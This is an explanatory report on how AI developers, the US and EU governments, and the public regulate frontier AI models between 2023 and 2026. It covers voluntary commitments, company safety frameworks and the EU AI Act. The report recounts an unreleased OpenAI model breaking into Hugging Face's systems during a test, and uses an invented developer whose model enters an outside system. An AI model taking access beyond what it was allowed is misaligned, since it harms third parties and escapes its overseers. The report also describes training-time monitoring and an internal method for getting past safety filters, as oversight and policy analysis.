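# How AI developers, governments and the public are settling their relationship while the rules are still changing

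## The parties, the kinds of rule, and five questions to ask of each

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. Before 2023 almost no rules addressed them as a group. By December 2026 they had made public promises to two US presidents, come under a European regulation and the laws of several American states, signed contracts with the military and faced lawsuits from private citizens. Nobody planned these rules as a set. The White House withdrew some and rewrote others, and the European Union began enforcing its main AI law two years after it came into force.

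### The parties

Developers do not act as a bloc. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general AI models, and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. A year later Meta joined an American promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). The other signatories are Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

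Legislatures write the statutes. In the EU, the Parliament and the member states' governments write them together. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both pass them, and they compete. California, New York and Illinois have led among the states, while Congress was still debating the FRONTIER Act in late 2026. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, as the Kansas site Wichita Liberty reported in December 2025 (*Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*).

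A regulator can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. The most important regulator for frontier developers is the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (the EU's term for models that can do many tasks and that other firms build into their own products). It is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, not an independent agency. Since 2 August 2026, as Christoph sets out, it can demand documents from a provider, examine a model directly, including its source code, and require the provider to fix the model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine providers that don't comply.

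The office is small for that job. The European Commission, in *European AI Office*, counts more than 125 staff in six units, several of which promote the use of AI rather than police it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher total and reports that 40 people work on AI safety. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. No American federal agency has comparable powers over AI models as such, though the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate developers under their general mandates.

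Government testing bodies examine models but cannot force a company to hand one over. The American body opened in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, and has since changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also dropped the word "safety" from its mission, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's page of that title, because the president now wants agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

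CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of what their models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release. Control of the centre may be shifting. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an October report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could immediately be reached for comment.

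Its British counterpart, UK AISI, also began as a "safety" institute, described in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, and is now called the AI Security Institute. It is a research organisation inside that department, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release. It depends on companies' cooperation, yet it has more than twice as many specialists as the EU has working on AI safety in the office that can compel companies to cooperate. The two head counts may not cover quite the same jobs.

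In May 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Unlike an ordinary customer, the department can also declare a supplier a danger to national security and shut it out of defence work. It did this to Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on keeping limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court then blocked the designation, as analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai recount.

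Courts get involved when one of these parties sues another. The plaintiffs now include users' families, authors, and people who accuse the developers of colluding to slow AI down.

Voters and users rarely help draft these rules, but users can sue or switch to a competitor, and voters choose the legislators. In November 2026 voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That answer combines two issues, and someone angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on frontier models.

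### The kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

In rising order of legal force, the rules are company policy, voluntary commitment, code of practice, executive order, contract, statute and court judgment.

A company policy is a text that a developer writes for itself. The most important is the safety framework, in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The management that adopted the framework can rewrite it.

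A voluntary commitment is a public promise, made to a government or the public, that no law requires and no court directly enforces. Biden obtained two rounds of these, in July and September 2023. The Accord is also a voluntary commitment. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes it as a single page with four promises: internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. On legislation, the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

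A code of practice gets its force from a statute. Under the EU AI Act, officials, companies and outside experts draft the code together, and a company may then sign it to show that it meets the Act's duties. Signing is optional, but the duties apply either way. Christoph notes that the Commission has said it will trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more demands for information and must answer in more detail. Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union.

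An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It binds officials, and it affects companies through what those officials then buy, test or prosecute. The policy database AGORA classifies Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI as applying mainly to government, and marks it as defunct.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, but it can go further than any law, since a buyer can insist on terms that no legislature has considered and a court will enforce them. A statute binds every company in its scope, whether or not the company agrees. The EU AI Act is a statute in this sense, although the EU calls it a "regulation", meaning a law that applies directly in every member state.

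A court judgment applies the other rules to one dispute. It ranks highest because even a government must obey it or appeal, as the Pentagon had to in its dispute with Anthropic. It normally binds only the parties to the case.

A rule's legal force is a poor guide to how much it changes a company's behaviour. A developer may keep to its own policy for years but break a law and pay the modest fine. Voluntary promises can also become law. Crowell & Moring point out that the FRONTIER Act contains many of the same steps as the Accord, so what six companies promised in September 2026 could become a legal duty for all of them.

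### A short timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Biden obtains voluntary safety pledges from leading AI companies | Crowell & Moring |
| November 2023 | The US AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, opens | Investing News Network |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Christoph |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI | Investing News Network |
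| August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply | Christoph |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Wichita Liberty |
| May 2026 | Eight AI companies agree to serve the military's classified networks | White House |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary government review of new frontier models | Crowell & Moring |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers | Christoph |
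| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | Crowell & Moring |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and the six companies set the Accord's first deadlines | CNA |

Much of the instability comes from the United States, and much of that comes from the White House. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order within a week of taking office. Seventeen months later he brought back something close to what he had scrapped, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Crowell & Moring attribute the new order, signed in June 2026, to concern about the hacking abilities of new models, and say that break-ins by AI agents have since strengthened the push for state laws.

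The European entries follow the Act's own schedule, but EU lawmakers amended the Act before all of it had taken effect. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on them in May 2026.

### Five questions

There are five questions to ask of each kind of rule: who wrote it, who can check compliance, what follows a breach, who can change it and how fast, and what the public gets to see. The answers can be very different for a company policy and a statute, even when both contain the same tests and promises of care.

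It is seldom clear who wrote a rule, because developers help shape many of the rules that governments issue. The June 2026 order is an example. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text, and that he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay to industry pushback, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the signed order gives it 30. Developers know their models better than any official, which is a fair reason to consult them, but they may also be responsible for what a rule leaves out.

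The AI Office can demand a model to check, while CAISI has to ask for one. Under the Accord, the companies have agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of 2026. Shareholders rely on a similar arrangement for company accounts, but there the law sets the auditor's duties. No such law sets duties for the Accord's auditors, although California has passed laws to validate AI auditors.

A company that breaks a rule can lose money, a customer, or only its reputation. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking a promise in the Accord carries no legal penalty.

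A president can issue or cancel an executive order in a day. That speed suits a fast-moving technology, but it makes the order a weak basis for any company's long-term plans. Amending the EU AI Act took most of a year. To allow for such delays, the Act lets the Commission adjust some technical thresholds on its own.

The public can see less than the companies do, and sometimes neither sees much. The June order required officials to finish a framework for model reviews by 1 August 2026. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they met the deadline but would not say whether they would publish the framework, and that several of the companies had not seen the details on the day of the briefing. Under the Accord, anyone can read the promises, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

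### The example developer

The rules are easier to compare when they all apply to the same company and the same facts. The example developer is an invented firm with an annual turnover of 40 billion, in either euros or dollars. It has trained a model with 3×10^26 computing operations. In an internal test, the model enters an outside organisation's system without permission.

Turnover matters because some fines rise with it. A computing operation, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. During training, a model makes predictions about an enormous quantity of text and other data, and after each batch the software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers. Each prediction and adjustment takes arithmetic, so the total number of operations grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. The total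 is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. With 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second, the example developer would need 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

Lawmakers use this number to decide which models deserve extra attention. Under Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's current edition, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". It is then classed as a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, and its developer has extra duties. The example developer's model took thirty times the threshold number of operations to train.

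The count measures the computation used in training, not the model's ability. Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation, so the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the figure as an initial threshold that officials should adjust over time and supplement with tests of what models can do. The count is practical because a company can work it out before training ends, and no one has to agree first on which test of ability to trust.

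The break-in is the harder part of the example because it happens before the model has any customers, and a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover it. The outside organisation has no contract with the developer and may not know about the intrusion. Unless a statute requires the developer to report it, the organisation may learn of it only if the developer chooses to tell it.

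## What companies promised in 2023 and 2024, and what they did

The earliest public promises that might have covered a break-in like the example developer's date from 21 July 2023. That day, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House and announced that all seven had accepted the same safety commitments, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

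### The White House list and the Seoul commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. On safety, companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack each model before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would also tell governments and other companies what they learned about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. On security, they would encourage outsiders to report flaws and protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers set in training, which would let anyone who copied them run the model). On trust, they would help users recognise AI-made audio and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study the effects of AI on society, and use their best systems to work on problems such as disease and climate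 change.

Some of these commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day they were announced that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The July text covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so, read literally, it never applied to a company that stayed a step behind its rivals. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model that the company itself had produced. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) describes both versions and notes that the companies intended to keep the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

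On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next, international round of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counts 16 first signatories, among them Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations joined later. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the main promise.

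At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sorts the text into three outcomes: managing the risks, answering for how the company manages them, and being open about both. Each signatory had to set thresholds, in advance, at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it promised not to develop or deploy that model. The 2023 White House commitments, in which companies agreed to test and report, did not go that far.

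### How a safety framework works

Three of the first Seoul signatories already had such a document. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Anthropic (2026) says the difficulty is that the risks don't exist when the company writes the policy and may emerge quickly afterwards. So the promises are conditional. A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, quoted the general form: if a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay the model if it needs time to put them there.

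OpenAI's treatment of Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, illustrates the procedure. It starts with a threshold, a written description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking. It rates a model "High" if the model removes the bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

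Staff then test the model against the description. A model that breaks into a hardened system has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have needed better tools or instructions, so companies act before they are sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. In May 2025, Anthropic had likewise put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them.

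The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI needs. The company must have them ready before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one, because a model that capable could do damage from inside the laboratory or if stolen. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would therefore slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

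The final step is to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI does internally. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Anthropic's original policy arranged the same steps into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of abilities with the protections that Anthropic needed before it could go further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that, if it fell behind, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

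Suppose the example developer signed the commitments in Seoul and adopted a framework like OpenAI's. Its model's unauthorised entry into another organisation's system is strong evidence of hacking ability, so staff would have to rate the model, and a Critical rating would require them to strengthen protections before continuing training. Under the White House list, the company should also share what it learned with governments and other developers. Neither the framework nor the list requires it to tell the organisation whose system the model entered. Neither sets a fine, so the company would owe nothing for ignoring them, even with a turnover of 40 billion.

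### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies. These were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined a year later. The scores counted only behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

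A zero on that item means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. It doesn't show that the company leaves them unprotected, and firms have a decent reason not to publicize their security measures. Still, several of these promises were meant to earn public trust, and they do little for it if outsiders can't check whether companies keep them. The study therefore measures disclosure more than safety. It also covers firms such as Nvidia and Palantir, whose main business is not training frontier models, so the average shouldn't be read as a grade for the leading laboratories.

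The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they publish about training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall came from adding new indicators and scoring several companies for the first time.

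Neither exercise assesses the quality of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, at the French non-profit SaferAI, did so in December 2025, scoring the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practices of its peers would have reached 52 percent. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so this is a hard standard for a document that most companies were writing for the first time. The gap between the companies' scores and 52 percent is harder to excuse, because a company could close it by adopting what its competitors had already done.

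At the first of these summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

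The best-known dispute over a single model concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened it to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, which critics found thin. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. Critics answered that a model in public use has been released, whatever the company calls it, and that the White House and Seoul commitments both called for openness about such models. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google maintained that it was meeting its public commitments.

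Both positions are defensible because neither text defines "release" or sets a deadline for a report. The critics' position better fits the purpose of a safety report, which does the most good before people start using the model. But no organization had the authority to rule on the question, so it remained unresolved.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. The old version defined capability levels and the protections needed at each to keep risk acceptable, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger that Anthropic replaced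 with more flexible responses. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer binding the company in advance. The argument behind these remarks is that if the most careful developer stops while others go on, dangerous models will arrive at about the same time, from companies that take fewer precautions, and the careful developer will have less influence over what happens next.

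That argument assumes that a pause by Anthropic would not lead anyone else to slow down, and that Anthropic's own models add little danger to what its rivals would create anyway. The second assumption gets harder to believe the closer Anthropic is to the front of the field. A conditional promise might also have had value as a signal even if Anthropic never acted on it, because a government that saw a leading laboratory stop would have a strong reason to ask why.

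Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to releasing a model and would rely on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He credited the company for admitting this openly, which he thought far better than quietly breaking the promise or changing the text just before a release. On LessWrong, some participants doubted that the original policy had ever promised a unilateral pause. One pointed to an earlier essay on such commitments, which warned that responsible companies might end up keeping them while others did not. But Anthropic's original sentence about pausing training contains no exception for rivals, and most readers would have taken it literally.

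Some of the harm to Anthropic has been social. The company drew early support and staff from people who feared that AI could end humanity, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split with that movement. Companies that abandon a voluntary commitment usually face this kind of backlash, and it wasn't enough to make Anthropic restore its old promise.

Version 3.0 relies on publication instead of a pause. Anthropic now keeps a list of dated safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and issues periodic Risk Reports. The goals are specific enough for outsiders to track. In February 2026 the company committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find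 such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic met the goal early, by its own assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the new approach. For the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes, the company sets out a chain of numbered claims, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and lists ways it could be wrong. Critics can dispute each claim separately, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that a model was safe. According to the report, Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Readers have to compare the versions to learn whether the rules became stricter.

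*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the research threshold as the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, in the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner considers the two statements consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to pause if the required protections weren't ready, but the new one requires it to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable.

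Anthropic set the threshold for itself in a voluntary policy. Since the listing, it must describe that threshold truthfully in its prospectus, because investors can sue a company over materially false statements there.

### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI had already allowed for competition in April 2025, when it revised its framework. Under the first version, the company rated each model after adding safeguards and would release only those rated "medium" or below. Under the revision, it instead judged whether the safeguards for a dangerous ability were sufficient, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not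 meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but only OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Events inside OpenAI prompted the next revision. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The finding about Astra followed weeks later. On 18 August OpenAI said it would change the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework had mainly tested whether a model was safe to release, but the break-in happened before release. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had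 underestimated what it could do.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists changes that apply during training. Software detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

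OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. A month later it proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* bases this proposal on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use, and acknowledges that AI developers can't yet match that rigour.

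According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model needed a safety review before employees could use it and another before its public release. OpenAI was also training its frontier models without live internet access and holding back a finished successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's standards. These arrangements still leave room for discretion, since the company writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions.

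Replacing the framework took longer than adopting the new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the company's safety posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and none is a new Preparedness Framework. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using the old ratings. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted security customers. A Critical rating, the highest in the framework, therefore does not prevent a release, but it limits who may have the model and under what protections.

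### Does competition defeat a voluntary promise?

Sceptics say voluntary commitments fail because a company makes a promise when it is easy to keep, then rewrites it, without needing anyone's permission, once rivals catch up and keeping it becomes harder. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 fits this account almost exactly, and OpenAI wrote the possibility of such a change into its framework ten months earlier. The stock market may add to the pressure. When Anthropic listed its shares, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried that public ownership would push it to protect its competitive lead, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

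OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 shows that a company's freedom to amend its own policy can also work in the public's favour. It paused training while its competitors were free to continue, and in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) it said the competitive disadvantage of pausing was real. Its new rules are stricter than the ones they replaced, and it put the monitoring in place within weeks, whereas a legislature would have needed months or years.

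It is hard to know how much of this was due to the framework. The finding about Astra required OpenAI to slow down, but the company had also just suffered an embarrassing break-in and was under close scrutiny, and either might have been enough to make it slow down. The pauses were also short. Nobody has yet seen what a frontier developer does when following its own rules would delay it by half a year and lose it the lead.

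Defenders of the voluntary texts argue mainly that lawmakers drew on them, and less that companies complied with them. California's statute makes large developers publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice asks signatories to do something similar. Companies had already used the sequence of threshold, test, safeguard and decision on real models and found where it went wrong, so legislators did not have to invent it. One lesson was that tests seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a useful rule has to apply when a company can't rule that out. Another, from the Hugging Face break-in, was that the rules have to cover training as well as release.

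A law of this type can make a company follow its framework without controlling what the framework requires, and I find no answer to this problem in the defenders' case. A developer that secretly breaks its own rules would be liable, but one that announces weaker rules first, as Anthropic did in February 2026, probably would not be.

Anthropic's reason for giving up the pause is an argument for legislation that sets its own requirements. If no company can reasonably stop alone, a law that requires all of them to stop would remove that excuse. Anthropic's chief executive seems to accept this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, lists steps that Anthropic has taken towards them voluntarily, and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Until Congress or another legislature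 passes such a law, the promises remain voluntary. In its prospectus, Anthropic discusses possible changes to its policies "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", but it could later amend those too.

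## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

A company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union can't opt out of the EU AI Act the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It can still influence how the law works in practice, because lawmakers set out the duties for these models in a few short paragraphs and left the detail to the code of practice, which AI companies helped to draft.

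### Duties for every general-purpose model

The duties apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation on the model and its development and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers must also give information about the model to businesses that build it into their own products, since a firm that makes a medical chatbot, for example, can't judge its product without knowing the model's limits.

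The other two duties concern training data. A provider needs a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including the rule that authors and publishers can refuse to let machines mine their work. It must also publish a summary of the content it used in training. In the Commission's template for this summary, a provider describes the types and rough amounts of data and lists its sources, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. The template requires more detail on some sources than on others, to protect trade secrets. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, says the summary should help copyright holders exercise their rights. A novelist can't use it to find out whether her book is in the data, but her publisher may be able to use it to work out which collections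 to ask about.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence can be exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright ones. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes in summarising the Commission's guidance. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

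### What changes above 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below that figure as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it.

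The example developer's chips together perform 10^20 operations per second, so they would pass the threshold after 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours into a 35-day training run. The company would have known this when it planned the run, so its two weeks to notify the AI Office may have started before training did. The AI Office could therefore know about the model long before any customer.

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, lists them for Reuters: the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents to the Commission; and protect the model against theft and misuse. Article 55 refers to risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and the Commission's case over the summer's break-ins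 may depend on that word.

These rules don't specify how many tests are enough or how soon a company must report an incident. Lawmakers expected technical standards to set these details, but standards take years to agree on, so the Act provides for a code of practice in the meantime.

### How the code came about, and what its chapters ask

The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. When the first draft appeared in November 2024, the drafters said the measures should be proportionate to the risks and simpler for small companies, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). They also wanted the requirements to be clear but flexible enough to adapt as the technology changed. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late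 and just over three weeks before the duties began.

The transparency chapter is the simplest. It contains a standard form on which providers record details such as a model's size, licence, training process and energy use. The form also indicates who may see each item.

Under the copyright chapter, a signatory promises to collect only web content it can lawfully access, without getting round paywalls, and to obey the files websites use to tell crawlers to stay out. It also promises to take steps to prevent its model from reproducing protected works and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. Publishers wanted stricter commitments and companies wanted looser ones. The chapter leaves the larger question of whether training on copyrighted work needs permission at all to the courts and copyright statutes.

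The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is by far the longest. Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it defines levels of risk in advance and explains which are acceptable. Before it puts the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report giving its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe.

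A signatory also promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Anthropic, which has signed the code, removed what is in substance the same promise from its own policy in February 2026. The two texts are compatible because the company itself defines "acceptable", much as it did before, but it must now justify the definition to a regulator that can ask for the evidence and disagree. The code therefore goes some way towards solving the problem of a law that makes companies follow their frameworks without controlling what is in them. How far depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject a company's reasoning, which it has not yet done in public.

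The chapter's deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model may have been involved.

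### Who signed, and what signing is worth

About two dozen companies signed the code at the start, including IBM, Cohere and small European firms. Arab48 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were still on the Commission's list in October 2026. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

The code gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate, and the Commission suggests comparing them with the code's. Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

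Signing also has a disadvantage. A company that has promised to report a breach within five days can visibly miss that deadline, while one that hasn't signed can argue over what the Act means by "without undue delay".

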